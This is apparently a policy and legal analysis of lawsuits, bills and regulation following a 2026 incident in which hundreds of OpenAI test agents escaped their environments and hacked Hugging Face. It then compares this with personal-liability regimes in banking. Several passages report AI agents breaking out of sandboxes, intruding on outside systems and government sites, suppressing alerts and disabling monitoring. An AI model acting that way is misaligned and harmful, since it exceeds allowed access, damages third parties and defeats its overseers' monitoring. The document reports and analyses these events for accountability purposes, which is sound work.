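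At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those suits concern a product in public use, whereas California is suing over how OpenAI developed and tested experimental models. Most of the people an escaped agent might harm have never bought anything from OpenAI, so a law about business practices is an odd way to protect them. California therefore relies on what OpenAI told the public, alleging in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company promised strict control and constant oversight of its experimental tests. If that promise was misleading, it doesn't matter much that the prototype was never for sale. OpenAI could still argue that hardly anyone chose ChatGPT because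 of what the company had said about its test environments.

The nuisance claim does not depend on customers, but it does require a serious harm or danger to the public. OpenAI can point out that the damage at Hugging Face was limited. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets. California is more concerned about what the next escape might do. Its best evidence is probably an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had announced tighter security, when an agent escaped its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. The state alleges that OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes but did not stop the training run, which continued for two hours until people intervened. Two hours is a long time given that OpenAI had just promised to react faster,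 though it is unclear whether its new 30-minute rule for severe alerts was in force that day or covered this alert.

California wants a court to make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants civil penalties and any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct. Those profits would be hard to identify because nobody was paying for the prototype, but the state could argue that false assurances about safety helped sell ChatGPT.

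Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also listed the company's technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for misbehaving models. If agents at other labs also escape, OpenAI can argue more convincingly that nobody yet knows how to contain them and that its precautions were reasonable for the time. That argument doesn't help much against the claim about misleading statements, because a company that knows a problem is common and unsolved has more reason to be careful about what it promises.

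The case was still at the stage of allegations in mid-November, and no court had ruled on either claim.

### The 80 losses of control

California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit.

The losses of control that OpenAI reported could range from an agent opening a forbidden website to hundreds of agents breaking into a company, so Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" does not necessarily mean there were 80 attacks. Some of the known cases were serious. California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one of the sites as containing health information.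 The law firm also reports that independent researchers linked OpenAI's agents to a May attack on RubyGems, a registry of shared software, which had to stop accepting new users for a time. OpenAI said it was investigating.

The difference between 27 and 80 is better evidence of how much OpenAI disclosed than of how much danger there was. OpenAI may have left out minor incidents, or cases it had not finished investigating, but outsiders cannot check whether the unreported cases were minor. It told Dickinson Wright's readers only what it had already said publicly, that it had notified "dozens of third parties". California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside organisations. When the state served a subpoena in October, Pusateri said that OpenAI would provide information about the incident and its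 response.

Bonta's complaint also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. It cites the company's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He would have had less to cite if OpenAI had published nothing, so executives at other companies may disclose less. A court could reduce that risk by treating prompt and complete disclosure as a reason for a lower penalty.

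### What $2,500 per violation could cost

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, and it has named two companies so far. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as one violation, which the Unfair Competition Law does not define. The table shows the total if the court imposes the maximum penalty and finds both companies liable for every violation.

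| If one violation is... | Number | Each company pays | Both pay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| the whole attack on Hugging Face | 1 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| an incident that OpenAI had made public | 27 | $67,500 | $135,000 |
| a loss of control reported to the state | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| an agent that joined the attack | about 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| an action that Hugging Face recovered from its records | about 17,600 | $44 million | $88 million |
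| a Californian who saw a misleading promise (invented figure) | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

If the court counts each incident as a violation, the penalty would be trivial for a company that Florida values at $850 billion. Counting each person who saw a misleading statement could make it substantial. This gives California a financial reason to stress what OpenAI told the public, even though the agents' conduct is the more alarming part of the case. The state would have to prove the number of violations, and the court could still award less than the maximum.

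### Suing a company over its culture

California names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. The state also lists "Does 1-100", placeholders for defendants it may name later. It does not name Altman or any other individual. It blames the attack on an "internal culture" that put growth and fast development ahead of safety and accountability.

Blaming culture doesn't identify who approved restarting the tests in July, and nobody can question a culture under oath or dismiss it. As Bovens observed, a state that sues the organisation is spared the work of finding out who was responsible. California has an excuse for not finding out if OpenAI did withhold most of what the state requested. A state that doesn't know who approved the restart would struggle to allege that Altman took part in it.

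California's wording, that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, reflects this uncertainty. An executive who ignored a warning may be personally liable, while one who never received it probably isn't. The state can leave open which of these happened for now in its claims against the company.

California has good reasons to sue only the companies. Altman cannot rebuild a test environment by himself, and the state avoids the dispute over personal participation that Florida faces. The evidence may also identify individuals, and the state could then name them in place of the placeholder defendants. But if OpenAI settles early, the public may never learn who approved the restart, and that person would not have to pay anything.

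Naming the Foundation as a defendant makes sense because its Safety and Security Committee was supposed to oversee safety throughout OpenAI. But a penalty against the Foundation would come out of money meant for charity, not from the directors who sat on the committee.

### Florida, a nonprofit and the Federal Trade Commission

Florida's June lawsuit was about ChatGPT and named Altman. The state has since added allegations about agents, including that AI developers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which products escaped test environments, created message boards or evaded monitors. Dickinson Wright reports that Florida wants a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". The order would also stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida or advertising it as safe, accurate or reliable. The state was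 still seeking the order on 9 November.

Of the official actions against OpenAI, this request would interfere most directly with future models. It is also ambitious, because a Florida judge would have to decide whether the state may restrict work done at OpenAI's base in San Francisco, who should approve the safeguards and how good they must be. By naming Altman as a defendant, Florida has come closer than California to blaming him personally for the agents, though its allegation is about AI developers in general rather than his own conduct.

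Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law and a California statute against computer intrusion. OpenAI is contesting the suit, pointing out that it published a technical report, slowed development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. Caution can therefore have some legal value, since an executive who shelves a model loses sales but can cite the decision in court.

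Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, brought none of these cases. The federal hacking statute lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000, but Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI entered its systems intentionally. The nonprofit may have a different problem, because a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, and the agents did not attack the nonprofit.

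The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, is also investigating AI companies. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The inquiry was still gathering evidence at that point. Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, told a panel in Washington that it would focus on companies' conduct and not treat an AI model as the responsible party (Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

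The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, will also be a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced in October. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027. Ferguson is leading an investigation of AI companies and will help run a task force for a president who prefers that those companies police themselves. The two jobs may be compatible, but a strong case against OpenAI would make the president's policy harder to defend.

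### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that somebody alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed the attack. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September that prosecutors would have trouble proving that the company intended the break-in, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

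The next day, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk, the bill would make operators liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. Developers would be liable for failing to adopt reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack. Developers would face criminal charges and civil claims, and federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

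Recklessness normally means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason. Courts cannot easily decide whether software knew of a risk, so the phrase presumably refers to the operator. Hawley explained it that way in a newspaper article, writing that users would be liable for deploying agents "in a reckless way", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

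The standard for developers is lower. A company that "had reason to know" of a danger may have failed to notice it, which is close to ordinary carelessness. People often pay damages for carelessness, but prison is a harsh penalty for it. Hawley described the criminal provisions more narrowly, saying prosecutors could charge companies that *know* their agents are capable of crimes and fail to create reasonable safeguards. If the bill requires actual knowledge for a conviction and uses the lower standard only for damages, this objection largely disappears.

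The bill could not be used to prosecute anyone for the July breach, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, but a similar breach in future would raise the same questions. OpenAI both developed and ran the agents, and it was measuring how well they could hack, so it could hardly deny knowing that they might. In a future case with the same facts, the argument would be about whether it was reasonable to leave the monitor off as a safeguard, and to restart the tests two days after agents had seized control of an internal service. The words "had reason to know" would also matter for a developer that avoided running such tests, because if only actual knowledge counted, ignorance would be a defence and companies would have a reason not to test.

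Murphy said the bill would force "the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly or face prison time", while Hawley has talked mainly about making corporations liable. By MeriTalk's account, Murphy's claim is at best half right, because the bill covers operators and developers, which will usually be companies, and a company cannot go to prison. Prosecutors can already charge executives who take part in a company's crimes. A chief executive who personally approved a test, knowing that its safeguards were inadequate, could therefore be at risk, but one who was simply in charge would be much harder to convict.

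American food and drug law addresses that problem by letting prosecutors convict an executive who had the authority to prevent a violation but did not. MeriTalk mentions no similar rule in the Hawley-Murphy bill. Without one, the bill would pose the greatest risk to executives who leave a record of reading the warnings and approving the test. An executive could respond by insisting on better safeguards or by letting a subordinate approve the test.

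Ohm wanted Congress to go further and make developers strictly liable, so that they would pay for harm their agents caused even if they had been careful. The law professor Ryan Calo argued in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to do this under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove that a company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its model. Under strict liability, they would not have to prove this, and courts would no longer need to decide who had read which alert. But careful developers would also have to pay for accidents that nobody knew how to prevent.

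Some developers are trying to shift liability to their customers. The law firm Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest developers now has commercial terms that make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A contract like this can settle which of the two companies pays for the damage, but it cannot transfer criminal guilt or bind a victim who never signed it.

### The White House accord and the frontier-AI laws

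The day before the Senate hearing, Trump announced that AI executives had signed a safety accord. The accord makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely and sets out "layers of controls and audits" that companies should adopt. Trump called it "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound, as Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

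Blumenthal is right that nobody can enforce the accord directly. A signatory that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it might still face a claim for deceiving its customers, similar to California's claim against OpenAI. This would work only for the more specific promises, because a court can find out whether an audit took place but can check very little about a promise to do something "safely".

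Several laws already provide for fines on frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with $50 billion in sales, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. In practice these fines fall on companies, and none of the three laws allows a chief executive to be imprisoned.

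California's act requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a loss of control generally counts only if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face agents injured nobody. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only under further conditions that would be hard to apply to a hacking test. This may help explain why Bonta based his case on older, broader laws. The state has since enacted two more AI safety laws, which cover audits and independent safety assessments, according to IAPP.

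In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. Penalties could reach $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors. OpenAI's two companies would need to commit 4,000 violations each to owe that much under California's Unfair Competition Law. A much milder proposal from Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler would create security standards for AI agents. These would be voluntary for most organisations, but the proposal would press companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

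### Why Anthropic got off more lightly

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. The FTC later subpoenaed both companies, so federal officials did not entirely single out OpenAI. But California sued only OpenAI, and the 15 states had addressed their August demand to OpenAI as well, even though Anthropic had disclosed its intrusions four days earlier.

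The scale of the incidents is one likely reason. About 700 agents joined OpenAI's attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and California could also cite the company's admission that it had lost control more than 80 times. That figure is not comparable with Anthropic's count of three, because it includes incidents in which no agent hacked anyone. An equally broad count for Anthropic could be much higher.

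Self-disclosure explains less, because OpenAI and Anthropic both announced their own part, OpenAI within about a day of discovering it. But Hugging Face had already publicly reported an unidentified intruder, so OpenAI's announcement solved a public mystery, while Anthropic's was one more incident in a month with many. OpenAI also lost some of the credit for openness when outsiders found other incidents before it had disclosed them.

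Mentioning a partner may also have helped Anthropic, because a misunderstanding about an internet connection sounds like an ordinary mistake and divides the blame. This is a weak excuse. Anthropic chose the partner and supplied the model, and a developer that hires someone to test a hacking model can check for itself whether the model is online.

The most convincing explanation is that OpenAI had been warned. Staff saw agents misbehaving in May and June, and the company restarted its tests in July after a serious intrusion into its own systems. An official can argue negligence much more easily from that history than from a single configuration error. But two companies are too few to show which difference mattered most, and state officials may simply have started with the better-known case.

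### Congress after the midterm elections

Altman declined Hawley's invitation to the September hearing. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Short notice is a fair reason to miss a hearing, but private meetings are a poor substitute because the executives aren't under oath and the public can't hear their answers. Seven weeks later, Altman discussed the breach at a newspaper's conference.

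OpenAI urged Congress on 9 September to pass AI safety legislation. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills that month. Hawley's hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, and most of the Republicans on his subcommittee emphasised competition with China.

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, so they will control the committees from January. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, joked on election day that somebody would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats and outside groups wanted to examine AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, among many other subjects. A Democratic-led committee could compel Altman to attend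 a hearing, but the hearing would compete for time with inquiries into chip exports, surveillance and Elon Musk's businesses.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was also reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill she had written with a Republican, to require more reporting of safety incidents. The new version would override only state AI laws that were less strict. The states have done the most to hold OpenAI to account for the breach, and a federal law that replaced stricter state rules could weaken their ability to do so. The Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

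### Voters and investors

In an NBC exit poll on 3 November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates. This is weak evidence of anger about Hugging Face. The pollsters combined AI with data centres, which people may dislike because they use a lot of electricity or because one is being built nearby. Voters could also have been worried about jobs, or have wanted the government to leave AI companies alone. The Democrats' victory doesn't establish that voters were angry about Hugging Face either, since people had many other reasons to vote for them.

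Investors' views are harder to measure because OpenAI has no listed shares. If it had been listed in July, its share price might have given the board a crude daily estimate of what the breach would cost. The clearest sign of a financial consequence is OpenAI's decision to postpone its share offering, which Altman connected with safety. But the company chose to postpone the offering, and that choice does not show how much less investors would have paid.

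Directors of a listed company may have to consider market losses and political pressure, as they did at the chip maker Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over a personal scandal that had raised national security concerns. The company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the following days, though concern about its chip exports was also growing. The directors said on 17 November that they did not intend to bring him back, but reinstated him six days later after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed them to.

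## Personal liability in banking: whether named decision-makers take fewer risks

None of the AI leaders in these cases is known to have paid a fine or damages for a safety decision, so we cannot tell from the cases whether a personal penalty would have made them more careful. Banking offers better evidence because governments have changed how much bankers personally stand to lose, and economists and regulators have studied how bankers behaved afterwards.

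### A model of the decision to release

Suppose a chief executive has to choose between releasing an AI model today and testing it for another few weeks. The early release is worth *b* to the chief executive personally, in money or prestige, and a delay would bring blame worth *d* from investors and colleagues. If the company releases now, there is a chance *p* of serious harm. If the harm happens, there is a chance *a* that somebody attributes it to the chief executive, who then loses *s*. Someone who thinks only about these personal consequences releases now if

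*b* + *d* > *p* × *a* × *s*

Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is $4 million, *d* is $2 million and *p* is 10 per cent, and that more testing would remove the danger. The chief executive then waits only if the expected personal loss is more than $6 million.

| Situation | *a* | *s* | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Outsiders will probably find out who decided | 90% | $100 million | $9 million | Wait |
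| Outsiders probably won't find out | 30% | $100 million | $3 million | Release |
| Everyone knows, but the chief executive has only $50 million | 100% | $50 million | $5 million | Release |
| Everyone knows, but insurers pay $80 million of the $100 million | 100% | $20 million | $2 million | Release |

With $100 million at stake, the chief executive decides against release once the chance of attribution passes 60 per cent. A rule that makes it easier to identify who approved a release can therefore matter a lot, even if the penalty stays the same. In the last two rows, the chief executive releases despite certain attribution because they have too little left to lose.

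The model leaves out conscience, which surely restrains some people. It also assumes that leaders know *p*. A chief executive who wrongly puts the chance of harm at 1 per cent expects to lose only $900,000 in the first row, so goes ahead with the release. A higher penalty might lead that person to run more tests and find out the true figure, or to avoid finding out.

### When the harm is bigger than anyone can pay for

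A chief executive who has $100 million and is certain to get the blame for any damage might be deciding whether to release two models. The first has a 10 per cent chance of doing $100 million of damage, and the second has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100 billion of damage. On average the second is ten times as harmful, at $100 million against $10 million. But the chief executive cannot lose more than $100 million in either case, so the expected personal loss is $10 million for the first release and $100,000 for the second. With $6 million to gain from a release, the chief executive would delay the less harmful model and launch the more harmful one. Waiting would be the better choice in the second case only if the personal loss exceeded $6 billion.

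This difficulty takes its usual name from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the law and economics scholar Steven Shavell. The paper calls people or companies "judgment proof" if they cannot pay in full what a court says they owe. Under strict liability, where injurers must pay however careful they were, a judgment-proof party has too little reason to take care.

A negligence rule can work better than strict liability, because a leader who has taken proper care owes nothing. Suppose the extra testing would halve the risk of harm from 10 per cent to 5, with $100 million at stake and any harm certain to be traced to the chief executive. Under strict liability, testing reduces the expected loss from $10 million to $5 million, which saves less than the $6 million gained by releasing now. Under negligence, testing reduces the expected loss from $10 million to nothing, so the chief executive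 waits. But a negligence rule works only if a court can determine what proper care would have been, and AI developers have no settled standard.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solution to the Judgment-Proof*, concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. An insurer with access to OpenAI's systems could have checked whether a monitor was running during the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, but would have found it much harder to judge whether the staff understood what their agents were likely to do. Another possible remedy is to require companies to hold enough assets to pay for accidents, though this may keep smaller companies out of the business.

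For very large harms, it makes sense to charge the damage to the company and to use personal penalties mainly to influence the manager making the decision. A manager responsible for a $100 billion disaster can't pay for it, while a company worth hundreds of billions can pay for much more. If the company reimbursed the manager, the personal penalty would lose its influence. Some economists have argued that it makes no difference whether the law penalises a company or its managers, since the two can move the cost between them through private agreements, but this assumes that each can pay its share.

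### New England's bankers and their wives' property

The best evidence that personal exposure affects risk-taking comes from changes to marital property law in nineteenth-century America. Traditionally, a husband controlled most of the property his wife brought to the marriage, and his creditors could take it if he could not pay his debts. States then passed laws protecting a wife's property from her husband's creditors. A banker who married after the change therefore had less to lose than one who married before it, even if they ran similar banks in the same region.

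Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, used this difference to study New England banks between 1867 and 1880. They compared banks whose managers had married before the laws with banks whose managers had married after them, looking at how much the banks borrowed relative to their own capital, how quickly they admitted losses and what kind of loans they made. The period included the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878, which tested how the banks coped.

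Banks whose managers had the newer protection borrowed more heavily, were slower to recognise losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression. All these effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen the most.

The bankers' wedding dates were not random. Those who married after a law were probably younger on average, and younger bankers may take more risks anyway. Bankers might also have chosen when and whom to marry partly for financial reasons. But youth alone would not easily explain why the effects were largest where the legal protection was worth most, so the case that liability itself affected risk-taking is fairly strong.

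Less risk-taking can be harmful if bankers become too cautious to finance useful investments. To test for this, Koudijs and colleagues looked at whether about 1,000 manufacturers in the 1870 census had adopted steam power, which was expensive to install. Firms in counties with more banking capital were more likely to use steam, and it made no difference whether the bank presidents managing that capital had married before or after the laws.

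This is encouraging, because it suggests that bankers with more personal liability avoided bad loans without depriving local industry of credit. The evidence covers only one technology, though, and lenders could judge a steam engine much more easily than a developer can judge a new AI model. A cautious AI developer might therefore hold back useful products more often than these bankers turned down good loans.

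### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets.

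The most senior managers need a regulator's approval before they start the job, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. The bank must keep a map showing who is in charge of what, and make named people responsible for certain matters, such as its approach to outsourcing. The senior managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and keep it within the rules. A failure there does not by itself put them in breach.

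The certification part covers less senior employees who could do significant harm. Their employers must confirm every year that they are fit for their jobs. Separate pay rules make banks hold back part of senior staff's bonuses for several years, so that the banks can cancel that part if a decision turns out badly.

In the model, the regime mainly raises *a*, the chance of attribution. It assigns responsibility for a project before anyone knows whether it will fail, when people have less reason to dispute who is responsible.

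### TSB's computer migration

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computers. The Spanish bank Sabadell then took over TSB and planned to move the bank to a version of Sabadell's own system. TSB hired Carlos Abarca from Sabadell as its chief information officer to design and manage the move. He had run SABIS, the Sabadell subsidiary that would build the new system, so he was now supervising a supplier he used to lead.

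The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) on Abarca describes what went wrong. TSB postponed the move it had planned for November 2017, a decision in which Abarca was instrumental. Almost a month before it had finished the new plan, the bank told the public that it would move in the first quarter of 2018. The work soon fell behind again. In January 2018 the bank's risk staff warned that an April date would mean departing from three of the principles TSB had adopted to keep the move safe.

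SABIS depended on 85 other suppliers. On 5 April 2018 it told Abarca in writing that it expected to be ready, and that three of the four suppliers it considered critical had confirmed they were ready. The fourth confirmation arrived on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its right to a copy of the Lloyds system. All but one of these assurances mentioned unfinished tasks or tests.

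Abarca did not ask for an updated assurance before the board considered the final decision on 18 April. He told the directors in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation "can be relied upon". His statement that his department was ready was otherwise identical to those of the other executives. The SABIS letter was in an online store of evidence but not in the board's papers, which included a 972-page memo.

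TSB moved its customers' data over the weekend of 20 to 22 April, after which it was practically impossible to reverse the move. The data arrived safely, but online, telephone and branch services failed. The problems affected 1.9 million customers and took at least eight months to resolve.

In December 2022 the two regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million, according to Scottish Financial News' *Former TSB CIO fined £81,620 for mismanagement of IT migration*. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings* reported that the bank also paid customers £32.7 million in redress. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca in April 2023, almost five years after the failure. It set the fine at £116,600, 15 per cent of his annual income of about £777,000, then reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early. It concluded that he had not taken reasonable steps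 to supervise SABIS. It did not find him dishonest or reckless, and it decided that the fine did not need to be increased to deter others.

The regime did make it easier to identify who was responsible. TSB's documents put Abarca in charge of the relationship with SABIS and listed him as the owner of the risk that the move would disrupt the bank. An investigator could therefore tell from the files who should have questioned the supplier's letter. In its published account of the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, OpenAI does not identify who approved restarting its tests on 7 July 2026.

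But naming a responsible manager did not prevent the failure. Abarca had held his formal responsibilities for two years by April 2018, and he still relied on a letter that mentioned unfinished tests. If he had foreseen the fine and thought there was a 10 per cent chance of disaster, his expected loss from the fine would have been about £12,000. A second public postponement could easily have seemed worse. However, he also risked his reputation and future jobs, which were probably worth far more to him than the fine. We also cannot infer from one failed migration how many risky ones the regime led other managers to delay.

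### What the evaluation found

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports that 94 per cent of senior managers surveyed thought the regime had changed behaviour for the better. About 70 per cent of the Authority's supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered fewer than 10 per cent of the roughly 1,500 institutions concerned. A well-chosen sample of that size can be good enough, but the managers were also answering their own regulator. This is a bigger problem, and the Authority advised caution because of it.

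Another survey, run by the Banking Standards Board independently of the regulators, asked bank employees whether their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. Agreement rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019, but the survey was covering a wider range of employees over time, so some of the increase may reflect a change in who answered.

There was less evidence of penalties. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious events for which they had cut variable pay, but the regulator could not show that the new regime had added to these cuts. Firms must also tell the regulators when they discipline a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority received 16 such reports in about four and a half years, although there were about 7,850 senior posts. The number may be low because senior managers behaved very well,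 but firms may also have avoided formal warnings that they would have had to report.

The evaluation does not show that banks took fewer risks. The regime applied to British banks at the same time, so there was no similar group outside it to compare them with, and most of the evidence was about opinions, procedures and pay. Koudijs and colleagues examined risk more directly, by looking at loans and losses, but they studied a very different kind of liability.

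Enforcement has not grown as much as some lawyers expected. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* counted 47 open FCA investigations into senior managers in April 2022 and predicted more fines within two years. Four years later, Mondaq's *The King's Speech* found no noticeable increase in action against individuals. Regulators had brought no case under the regime's duty of responsibility, which lets them pursue a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. The case against Abarca used a separate conduct rule.

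### The reforms of 2026

The British government now wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. The first reforms took effect in April 2026 and were modest. They gave firms more time to report changes in managers' responsibilities and cut the number of certified roles by about 15 per cent, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *FCA and PRA confirm changes to streamline senior manager accountability* (2026).

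On 22 October the regulators proposed going much further, by abolishing the certification part of the regime and letting firms notify them of many senior appointments instead of seeking approval, according to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026). Chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs would still need approval. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects about 43 per cent fewer applications for approval, and the two regulators think the changes would save firms around £2 billion over ten years, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026). Firms can respond until 22 January 2027, and some of the changes need legislation.

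*UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the regulators accept a lighter regime may carry somewhat more risk. One proposal would abolish the catch-all senior role that Abarca held, but only at firms that the FCA alone regulates, so it would not have applied to TSB, which both regulators oversaw.

These plans are poor evidence that personal accountability failed, because they keep accountability for the most senior people and mostly remove checks on everyone else. They do show how much paperwork a simple idea can create. Anyone designing a similar regime for AI companies would do well to start with a short list of people and decisions.

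### Avoiding blame without reducing the danger

In the model, leaders can lower their expected loss by reducing *p*, the chance of harm, which is what liability is meant to make them do. They can also reduce *a*, the chance that anyone attributes the harm to them, which is often easier.

Committees are the traditional way to avoid personal responsibility, because they create what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. TSB's executives gave identical statements, which had some of the same effect even though the regime had given each of them separate duties. Banks can keep their committees when they name a responsible person, but that person has to be able to stop the decision. Most firms told the regulator that individual duties fitted well with the board's collective ones.

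Liability for ignored warnings also gives leaders a reason to want warnings kept out of writing. Testers may start to raise problems only in conversation, and managers may ask them to. A law can discourage this by making leaders responsible for what they should have asked about. The case against Abarca rested largely on his failure to obtain assurance, so knowing less would have been a weak defence.

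Personal liability may discourage outright concealment in some cases and encourage it in others. The New England bankers with less at stake were slower to recognise losses, so protecting leaders from liability does not make them honest. But once harm has happened, leaders can no longer prevent it, and hiding the cause may be the only way left to reduce their personal loss. Cruise's managers were in roughly this position the morning after their car dragged a pedestrian. A regulator can make concealment less attractive by punishing it more heavily than the original mistake.

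Some leaders will become too cautious. People told the British regulator that firms might replace senior managers with people from similar backgrounds because such candidates looked safe to approve. Firms were also nervous about hiring anyone whose reference contained an adverse comment, though people can learn from mistakes. Overcautious leaders at an AI company might shelve a useful medical model.

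The last method is to blame a subordinate. A chief executive can make a head of safety formally responsible for a launch without giving them the staff or authority to delay it. Abarca was not in this position, since he managed the TSB project and had already helped to postpone it once. Cruise came closer when it made a paralegal primarily responsible for its crash reports. The British rules address this by requiring senior managers to take reasonable steps when they delegate. For AI companies, a useful check would be whether the person named as responsible had ever stopped a release or a test, and what happened to them afterwards.

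### Judging the decision or the result

A regulator can judge leaders by how they reached a decision or by how it turned out. In a 1999 review of experiments on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically when they know in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose opinion they cannot guess. People who expect to answer only for results are more inclined to defend what they have already done, and may stick with a failing plan in the hope of rescuing it.

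When disasters are rare, results are an especially bad guide to whether a decision was sound. If a reckless release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, about 999 out of every 1,000 such releases will end well, and the people who approved them will look like good judges of risk. A careful leader may still have a disaster through bad luck. Someone therefore has to examine the decisions that turned out fine as well as those that went wrong.

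Britain's "reasonable steps" standard concerns how a decision is made, but the Prudential Regulation Authority investigated Abarca because the migration failed. If TSB's system had happened to work that weekend, his reliance on the SABIS letter would probably have attracted no penalty. AI companies have more opportunities to learn from near misses. An independent reviewer could pick a few launches at random each year, including successful ones, and ask what the testers said and who answered them.

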